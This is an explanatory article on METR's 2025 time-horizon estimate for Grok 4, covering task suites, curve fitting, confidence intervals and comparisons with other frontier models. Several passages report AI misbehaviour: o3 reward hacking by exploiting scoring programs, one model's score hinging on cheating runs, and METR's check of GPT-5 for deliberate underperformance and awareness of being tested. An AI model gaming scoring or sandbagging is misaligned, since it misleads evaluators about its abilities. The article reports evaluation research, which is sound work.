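# METR's 2025 Time-Horizon Measurement of Grok 4

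## How METR measures a time horizon

In July 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes on METR's software tasks, meaning METR expected it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48 minutes to nearly four hours. METR had never published a higher estimate for any model.

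METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, studies what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not xAI, among its past partners in pilot risk assessments. Those partners have given METR access to their models. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 to paying subscribers and developers on 9 July 2025. In its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI called it "the most intelligent model in the world" and credited reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors. xAI chose the benchmarks in that announcement, while METR, an outside organization, produced the time-horizon figure.

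### Tasks and human baselines

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It measures how long a task a model can handle, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. Many other benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to real work, and strong models soon reach the top of the scale.

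METR's suite, now called TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplies 97 of them, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These HCAST tasks take people from a minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, using custom code for a graphics processor.

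RE-Bench adds seven research problems in machine learning engineering, and METR treats each as eight hours long. The remaining 66 tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), take people between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, judging by their names. METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the oldest models it tested, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, fail every task longer than a minute. METR (2026) describes TH1.1, a version of the suite enlarged to 228 tasks in January 2026, but METR's 109-minute figure for Grok 4 comes from the earlier version, TH1.

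METR measured the length of tasks by timing people on them, collecting more than 800 human baselines that total 2,529 hours. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals with an average of about five years of experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the models while METR recorded their screens, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts model success better. The RE-Bench tasks keep their fixed length of eight hours, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful baseline.

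The calculation of task length excludes failed human attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Excluding the failures probably makes the longer tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes the models look somewhat weaker. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their human experts the same way they did for the models, the result was about an hour and a half, which is less than Grok 4's. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task with better expected earnings. Grok 4's higher number is therefore not evidence that it outperforms METR's experts.

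### Running and scoring the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it work on a computer, METR puts it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it as an agent. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes one Python or Bash command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a usage limit. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task. METR now usually does six runs per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of latest measurements.

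Before the real runs, METR tries the model on a separate set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. The effort spent on this step can greatly affect the result. For the March 2025 paper, METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore call their results a reasonable lower bound. A model's measured time horizon may be a little shorter if METR is less familiar with its developer's systems.

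A program scores each run, and the analysis uses only whether the run passed or failed. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On HCAST this is the target that the human experts had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A model that falls just short gets no partial credit. With partial credit, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had a time horizon of nearly two hours instead of about one, though Kwa and colleagues think partial credit overstates what recent models can do.

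Automatic scoring also means that a model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of its HCAST runs, but on one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run METR generated. METR now searches the runs for reward hacking with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide the scores.

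The standard method counts cheating as failure. That choice probably made little difference for most of 2025's models, but METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on it. The standard method gave 11.3 hours, while counting the cheating runs as successes pushed the estimate past the range where METR trusts its test, as reported in eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

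### From passes and failures to a time horizon

At this point METR has a length for every task and a record of the model's passes and failures on it. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from task length:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential is 1 and the predicted chance of success is one half. METR finds the h and β that best match the model's record. Because HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks, METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate the result.

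Take an invented model with h = 64 minutes and β = 0.7. The formula gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

With this slope, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success, from 1:1 at 64 minutes to 1:2 at 128 minutes and 1:4 at 256 minutes. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives t = h × 2^(−1.39/β), which is about 16 minutes for this model. A second model with the same h but a slope of 1.4 would have an 80% time horizon of about 32 minutes. Among real models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes.

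The 80% figure is a useful reminder that succeeding half the time is far from succeeding reliably, but it is not a separate measurement, because METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure. In clarifications METR published nine months after the paper, one of the paper's main authors pointed out that a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% time horizon. The extra successes on those tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 80% line at a shorter task length.

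### Common misreadings

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for how long a model can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things. Grok 4's time horizon therefore doesn't show how long Grok 4 ran.

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may have a much higher or lower than 50% chance of completing a particular two-hour task, because the curve averages over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty for a model even when people need the same time for them. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and found that the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. The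 outcome varied from run to run only on the rest.

The number also applies only to the kind of work in the suite, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied its method to other fields, time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions, a program can check the answer, and nobody has to coordinate with colleagues. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found an average score of 3.2. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional point was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in the success rate, after accounting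 for task length.

METR's human times are those of people who come to a task with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. In a small experiment, METR gave its outside experts real problems from one of its own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Adding simple comments to ten Python files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. A task of 1 hour 50 minutes on METR's scale could therefore take only minutes for someone who knows the project, and any estimate of saved labour based on Grok 4's time horizon should account for this difference.

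### The seven-month doubling time

METR was more interested in the trend than in any single model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and plotted each one's time horizon against its release date. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. The first version of the paper gives a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, and a revised version gives 207. Kwa and colleagues already suspected that the pace had increased since 2024, but they had too few models to distinguish a faster trend from noise.

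The plot uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same vertical distance. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line, and the steepness of the line gives the doubling time. GPT-2's time horizon was a few seconds at most, an early GPT-4's was about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. On an ordinary scale, the first two points would almost overlap at the bottom. Going from three seconds to an hour takes about ten doublings, and ten doublings in six years is about one every seven months.

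The scale also shows why METR trusts the trend more than the individual points. If every measured time horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would move the whole line down without changing its slope. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post announcing the finding, any forecast from the line would shift by about two years.

Kwa and colleagues ran all their models through the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the regular doubling could in principle have reflected those two firms' progress rather than AI development in general. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also lists evaluations of models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but none of these had taken the lead. Grok 4 did, and xAI had trained it on its own cluster, so it was the first chance to see whether a third lab's best model would land near the trend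 line. It was a better test of whether another company could keep the pace than of whether the pace would last. xAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which Kwa and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the faster growth since 2024.

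## The Grok 4 result and its error bars

METR announced its Grok 4 result on 31 July 2025. It estimated a time horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes, narrowly above its estimate for OpenAI's o3. The upper end of the confidence interval was 3 hours 52 minutes.

### What METR published

In a table from January 2026, METR gives the same result unrounded, as 109 minutes, with an interval of 48 to 235 minutes. The upper end is three minutes higher than in the announcement, probably because METR computes the interval from random redraws of its data, which vary slightly each time. Two tables in the same release give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 122 minutes, but the interval is 59 to 252 minutes in one and 56 to 247 in the other.

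The table has no TH1.1 figure for Grok 4. METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models on the larger suite and left out the rest for various reasons, such as a model no longer being publicly available or having been far from the frontier when it came out. METR doesn't say which reason applied to Grok 4.

In the update log on METR's page of measurements, the Grok 4 entry is dated 20 July 2025, eleven days before the announcement. The log's dates may be when METR finished each measurement, since the GPT-5 entry is dated the day before METR published its GPT-5 report. Grok 4 was released on 9 July and an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so METR could have finished by 20 July.

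METR does not appear to have published a full report on Grok 4. As of May 2026, METR's *Evaluation reports* page listed none, though it did list reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR had evaluated without their developers' involvement. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions Grok 4 only in a list of other models evaluated.

METR has published its general procedure but not the details of its Grok 4 evaluation, including the scaffold, the token budget (how much text the model could process in each run) and the number of runs that reviewers rejected as cheating. Too small a budget would make Grok 4 look weaker than it is, and undetected cheating would make it look stronger. The setup can change the results considerably. When METR moved the same tasks to new evaluation software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6. The drop in task scores was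 statistically significant for both models.

### How METR computes the interval

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times to estimate how much a result would vary. METR first draws task families at random from its suite, with replacement, so some families come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each task, in the same way. It uses this resampled data to recalculate the weights and fit a new logistic curve, which gives a new time horizon. METR did this 10,000 times in the revised version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The 95% confidence interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

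Each redraw leaves out about 37% of the families, so the artificial suites differ considerably. Redrawing the runs matters much less, because a model tends to pass or fail the same task every time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of model-task pairs. METR's type of curve would have predicted about 60% if the runs had been independent. To narrow the interval, METR therefore needed more tasks, since running Grok 4 a few more times on each one would have helped very little.

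The interval mostly shows how much the estimate could change with a different set of similar tasks. For example, when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, but stayed within the original interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

For Grok 4, the upper end of the interval is 4.9 times the lower end (235/48), or 2.3 doublings. That is about 15 months of progress at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about a year at the 165-day doubling time METR measured for models released since 2023. The lower end is below METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the upper end is above its TH1 estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025.

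### Reconstructing Grok 4's curve

The 50% time horizon is one point on a curve, and a second point determines the rest. A forum commenter who compared models' 50% and 80% time horizons put the ratio for Grok 4 at 7.14. Dividing its 50% time horizon of 109 minutes by 7.14 gives an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, and the slope β is 1.39/log₂(7.14), or about 0.49. Another forum user, tdko, wrote in *tdko's shortform* after GPT-5's release that the best earlier 80% time horizon was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4's must have been shorter, which is consistent with 15 minutes.

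With these values, the curve gives the following predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success for Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 99.5% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 60% |
| 1 hour 49 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

This is a flat curve. According to Kwa and colleagues, a model's 80% time horizon is usually four to six times shorter than its 50% time horizon, which corresponds to a slope between 0.54 and 0.69. In the commenter's comparison, the only model before Claude Opus 4.5 with a higher ratio than Grok 4 was a version of DeepSeek-R1.

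A flatter curve makes the time horizon harder to estimate precisely. Near its midpoint, a curve with a slope of 0.49 falls by about 12 percentage points for each doubling of task length. If the success rates in that region are off by 10 percentage points, the task length at which the curve crosses 50% changes by a factor of about 1.8. With a slope of 0.7, the same error changes it by a factor of about 1.5.

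METR's other intervals fit this explanation. The upper end of the interval was 4.1 times the lower end for GPT-5, 4.3 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 4.9 times for Grok 4. The first two models had longer time horizons than Grok 4, so a shortage of long tasks does not fully explain the width of Grok 4's interval.

### Failures on very short tasks

Another forum comment, from August 2025, pointed out that Grok 4 had failed some tasks that take people two to four seconds and some that take two to four minutes, and had done badly on tasks that take two to four hours. The commenter argued that such failures might have lowered its 80% time horizon to 15 minutes, causing the metric to understate what Grok 4 could do.

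This is plausible for the 80% time horizon. The fitting method penalizes a curve by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so confident wrong predictions are penalized heavily. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds a penalty of 0.7. A failure on a four-second task adds 5.2 with Grok 4's slope and would add 7.5 with a slope of 0.7. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

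Short-task failures have the opposite effect on the 50% time horizon. They flatten a strong model's curve, so it crosses 80% earlier and 50% later. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Among the models METR examined, only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% figure, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite. Failures on short tasks may therefore have slightly raised Grok 4's 50% figure of 109 minutes, and they give no reason to think it is too low.

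The slope may also be partly noise. METR compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicts better than separate ones on all but one of their 12 measures. Grok 4's unusually flat curve may therefore reflect which tasks it happened to fail more than a lasting trait of the model. With a typical ratio of five, its 80% time horizon would be about 22 minutes.

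Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is another reason to be careful with the 80% figure. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for a model rises evenly with each doubling of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Grok 4's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes is in the middle of this flat range, where a small change in the success rate can change the estimated horizon a lot. Its 50% time horizon is well outside the range.

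### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The poor results on tasks of two to four hours would have lowered the 50% time horizon, but they come from very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite, six of them between two and four hours. Grok 4's interval covers almost exactly that one-to-four-hour range.

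According to the critique, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also struggled there, succeeding on about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the two- to four-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Those failures lowered its fitted curve and therefore its time horizon. If these six tasks are unusually hard for their length, METR's figure understates Grok 4's ability on typical tasks of that length. The bootstrap allows for this possibility, since many redraws leave out some of the six, but it cannot show how Grok 4 would have done on a larger set of tasks.

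The logistic curve compensates for the shortage by using tasks far from the 50% point to help locate it. One commenter on the critique instead estimated the success rate at each task length only from tasks of similar length, and kept every length at which a rate of 50% could not be ruled out. The resulting intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, but the overall trend was similar. METR's interval for Grok 4 therefore depends partly on the assumed curve, and would probably be wider without it.

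*How to game the METR plot* also argues that a developer could raise its score, even unintentionally, by training on the right subjects. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and many of those in the range that mattered in 2025 are cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which developers train on anyway. The range has only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would noticeably change the score. The critique offers no evidence that xAI did this. METR later found that removing the tasks with public statements and solutions generally changed 50% time horizons by only 5 to 10%, although the time horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. This gives some reassurance about leaked answers but does little to address targeted training, because the private tasks cover similar subjects.

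The critique's third argument is that the time horizon may add little to a plain success rate. Its author recovered the exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy, task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7. A METR employee replied that other curves also produce an exponential trend, because task lengths in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. But the argument has merit for a single model. METR found that assuming the same slope for all models predicts better, as did Nguyen and Fithian. Under that assumption, a model's time horizon depends only on its total weighted score, so the 109 minutes is best read as Grok 4's overall success rate converted into a unit that is easier to interpret.

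One of the paper's main authors wrote, in METR's clarifications on the method's limits, that METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Grok 4's are slightly wider, at a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 2.2 above it. The same author saw little point in caring whether a model is just below the frontier, 10% above the previous best or 20% above it, and acknowledged that the suite was running short of tasks longer than two hours.

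### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap redraws tasks and runs but treats each task's length as exact, although the lengths are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included the uncertainty in human task times when estimating time horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the same increase applies to Grok 4 on the logarithmic scale, its interval becomes roughly 43 to 262 minutes. Random errors in human times thus add fairly little uncertainty, because they partly cancel out across tasks.

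Errors that push all the human times in the same direction do not cancel out. For example, METR's experts might have been slower than other professionals. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Grok 4's time horizon could then be anywhere from 47 to 251 minutes, a range about as wide as METR's confidence interval. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR excludes, raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. The same increase would put Grok 4's time horizon between 2 hours 20 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

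The alternative curves that METR tried mostly lowered recent models' 50% time horizons, by up to 35%, and raised 80% time horizons by up to 100%. METR chiefly illustrates these effects with Opus 4.6, and most other models changed less. METR also tried to estimate what the time horizons would be with perfectly measured task lengths, by adding extra noise and projecting the effect backwards. This made no substantial difference to the 50% time horizons of models before Opus 4.5, including Grok 4, but it consistently raised the 80% ones. METR concludes that the results of reasonable modelling choices generally stay within the published intervals, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty.

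METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, which until 3 March 2026 penalized steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% time horizons. METR published both versions of the Grok 4 figure before the correction, so the 109 minutes may be somewhat too high, and part of the curve's flatness may come from the penalty.

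## Grok 4 beside other models of mid-2025

The table below lists Grok 4 with six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April and September 2025. The time horizons come from METR's January 2026 release and were all measured on TH1, the original suite of 170 tasks.

| Model | Developer | Release date | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
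| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 75 | 38–132 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 86 | 44–144 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 94 | 48–165 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 109 | 48–235 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | 114 | 56–215 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September 2025 | 122 | 59–252 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 138 | 68–281 |

The figures METR first announced differed from these by a few minutes. According to posts in tdko's forum thread, they were 68 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4, 80 for Claude Opus 4, 92 for o3, 113 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 137 for GPT-5.

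Grok 4's time horizon of 109 minutes lies inside the interval of every other model in the table. The models' raw scores are close too. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* put the overall success rate at 66% for o3, which has a time horizon of 94 minutes, and 70% for GPT-5, which has one of 138 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, Grok 4's lead over o3 is about two fifths of GPT-5's. If the three models' success curves had similar slopes, Grok 4's lead would amount to one or two percentage points, or two to three tasks out of 170.

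### Grok 4 against o3

In its July announcement, METR compared the two models directly. Grok 4 had the longer time horizon in about three quarters of the bootstrap samples, short of the 97.5% usually required for statistical significance. Two equally capable models would each lead in about half.

This comparison is more informative than checking whether the two intervals overlap. METR computes the published intervals separately for each model (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026), so each interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, even though much of that uncertainty is common to both models. A sample with many hard cybersecurity contests would probably lower both time horizons, and one with many easy tasks would raise both. These shared effects largely cancel out when both models are compared on the same redrawn tasks. METR (2026) gives this correlation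 as the reason error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for single models.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation. On a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are about 0.41 for Grok 4 and 0.31 for o3. The gap between the two estimates is ln(109/94), or about 0.15. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.41² + 0.31²), or about 0.51, and Grok 4 would lead in only about 61% of samples. For it to lead in 75%, the standard error of the gap must be about 0.22, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8.

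With that much correlation, overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether two models differ. If two models have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but with a correlation of 0.8, a gap of 1.2 standard errors would already be significant. For example, o3's scores dropped significantly when METR moved to new evaluation software, even though the intervals, 49 to 171 minutes with the old software and 39 to 150 with the new, overlap almost entirely. METR detected the drop with a paired t-test, which compares the scores task by task.

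Grok 4's lead over o3 was too small to be statistically significant even on this more sensitive kind of test. A standard error of 0.22 means that Grok 4's time horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 25% shorter than o3's to nearly 80% longer.

### The reversal at 80%

METR also announced that Grok 4's 80% time horizon was shorter than those of o3 and Claude Opus 4. It was about 15 minutes, compared with 20 for each of the other two. Grok 4 leads at 50% but trails at 80% because its success rate falls more gradually than theirs as tasks get longer.

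The task length at which Grok 4 overtakes o3 follows from the two curves. The forum comparison that gives a ratio of 7.14 between Grok 4's 50% and 80% time horizons gives 4.39 for o3. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.65 for o3, compared with 0.49 for Grok 4. The curves meet at the task length t where both predict the same chance of success:

0.49 × (log₂ 109 − log₂ t) = 0.65 × (log₂ 94 − log₂ t)

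Solving for t gives log₂ t ≈ 5.9, or a task length of about one hour. The fitted curves predict the following success rates on either side of that point:

| Task length | Grok 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 48% | 44% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 18% |

Taken at face value, the curves put Grok 4 ahead of o3 only on tasks longer than an hour. On shorter tasks, it trails by at most about five percentage points. Rounding has little effect on the crossing point, which moves to 54 minutes if o3's 80% time horizon is exactly 20 minutes. Sampling error is a much bigger problem. A post in tdko's thread gives the 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 8 to 65 minutes. If the intervals for Grok 4 and o3 are similarly wide, the gap between 15 and 20 minutes is weak evidence of a real difference.

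Both models' 80% time horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates are nearly flat across task lengths. If a model succeeded on 81% of tasks at every length in that range, its 80% time horizon would be more than 30 minutes, but at 79% it would be less than 2 minutes. Although real curves are not completely flat there, a very small difference in success rates could still produce the gap between the models' 15- and 20-minute horizons.

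Nguyen and Fithian used data from TH1.1, for which METR published no Grok 4 estimate, so their result applies to Grok 4 only indirectly. The result also matters less for the comparison at 50%. Their method changed the estimates most for models with 50% time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, their curves were nearly the same as the ordinary logistic ones.

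Their two preferred statistical models give a further reason to doubt the reversal. Both assume that all AI models share one slope, so whichever of two AI models leads at 50% also leads at 80%. In tests on task families left out of the fit, both had better point estimates on all 12 measures than the logistic curve with a shared slope, which already predicts better than METR's separate slopes. The evidence for the reversal is weak, but these results don't rule it out, because a shared slope can predict better on average even if Grok 4 is unusually unreliable on short tasks.

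The same argument weakens Grok 4's lead at 50%. If the models shared a slope, Grok 4's extra failures on tasks under an hour would count against its extra successes on longer ones, and its 15-minute lead over o3 could shrink or disappear.

### GPT-5 takes the lead

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a week after METR announced the Grok 4 result. METR published its GPT-5 report the same day, estimating a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August, has a time horizon five minutes longer than Grok 4's in the January 2026 figures. By those figures, Grok 4 was the frontier model for just under four weeks after its release.

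GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 is also uncertain. If the two models' errors have the same correlation of about 0.8, GPT-5 would have the longer time horizon in roughly five out of six bootstrap samples. That is stronger evidence than METR had for Grok 4's lead over o3, but it is not statistically significant.

METR published far more about how it measured GPT-5's time horizon than about how it measured Grok 4's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a three-week evaluation in which OpenAI provided all the background information METR asked for and, in some tests, access to the model's reasoning. METR separated real failures, which reflect a limit of the model's ability, from spurious ones. GPT-5 never succeeded on at least seven tasks where METR was confident that the failures were real. The distinction mattered because GPT-5 was nearing the top of the test's range, where a few broken tasks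 could hide how capable a model is.

Leaving out the spurious failures would have raised GPT-5's time horizon by 18%, from 137 minutes to 161. METR's evaluators also thought GPT-5 could have benefited from a larger token budget. Both points suggest that the 137-minute estimate was somewhat low.

METR did not publish checks for spurious failures or the token budget for Grok 4. Its standard procedure covers both, so it may well have looked at them, but outsiders cannot tell how much either would have changed the result. An 18% increase would put Grok 4 at about 128 minutes, only ten minutes below GPT-5's unadjusted figure in the table. Adjusting only one model would distort the ranking, so the fairest comparison is between the two unadjusted figures.

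METR also used a monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini to check 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, and found no clear evidence of it. But when METR read runs by hand, it found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and once correctly recognized a METR task. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance. Such statements matter because a time horizon reflects only the abilities METR manages to draw out of a model. METR published no similar statements from xAI.

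METR may also have had less time to work on Grok 4 than on GPT-5. It lists its GPT-5 report as a partnership with the developer. The update log dates the Grok 4 measurement to 20 July, eleven days after the model's release. If METR had no earlier access, it had about half as long to work on Grok 4 as on GPT-5. Less preparation usually lowers a model's score, so the difference in treatment probably favoured GPT-5, though the published information doesn't show how much.

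### The ranking on the enlarged suite

In January 2026, METR re-measured three of Grok 4's contemporaries on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4's time horizon rose 18%, from 86 minutes to 101, o3's rose 29%, from 94 minutes to 121, and GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The order of the three stayed the same, but the gaps widened. GPT-5's lead over o3 grew from 47% to 77%, and o3's lead over Claude Opus 4 grew from 9% to 20%.

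To build TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which better tests what strong models can do near the top of the range. METR has human times for only five of these and estimated the length of the rest. It attributes the changes in time horizons mainly to the new task mix and to random variation between runs.

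The new evaluation software had a smaller effect overall, but the effect varied by model. On the original tasks, it lowered o3's time horizon but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, though the change in Sonnet 4.5's task scores was not statistically significant. On the enlarged suite, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, so its increase came from the change in tasks.

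METR did not re-estimate Grok 4, so its 109 minutes can't be compared with any TH1.1 figure. Grok 4 would appear to be behind o3, whose new figure is 121 minutes, even though it was 15 minutes ahead when METR measured both on the same test. There is no reliable way to convert the old figure either. If Grok 4's estimate had risen by between 18% and 55%, like those of the three models above, its TH1.1 time horizon would be between 129 and 169 minutes, which ranges from slightly above o3's new figure to 40% above it. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, rose by only 7%, and the same increase would put Grok 4 at 117 minutes, just behind o3.

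## Does the trend hold beyond OpenAI and Anthropic?

Grok 4's time horizon is close to what METR's trend predicted, but the trend can be read in two ways. It could mean that the best available model's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, whichever lab built it, or that each lab's models follow their own exponential. If one lab made no progress for a year while two rivals kept improving, the best model's time horizon would stay on trend even though the first lab's models had fallen below it.

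Grok 4 is evidence about the frontier because it was briefly the frontier model. It can't show whether xAI's models follow an exponential trend, because as of September 2026, METR's page had a time horizon for only one xAI model. Estimating a growth rate requires at least two measurements, and distinguishing exponential growth from other kinds of growth requires at least three.

### Grok 4 against the trend line

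Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and 135 days later xAI released Grok 4. METR's TH1 estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 56 minutes. If time horizons double every d days, Grok 4's predicted time horizon is 56 × 2^(135/d) minutes.

In March 2025, before Grok 4 existed, METR published a doubling time of 212 days. That trend predicts a time horizon of 87 minutes for Grok 4, and the measured 109 minutes was about 25% higher. The later doubling times come from data that include Grok 4 and its successors. They predict 90 minutes from the trend for models since 2019 (doubling every 196 days), 99 minutes from the trend since 2023 (165 days) and 132 minutes from the trend since 2024 (109 days).

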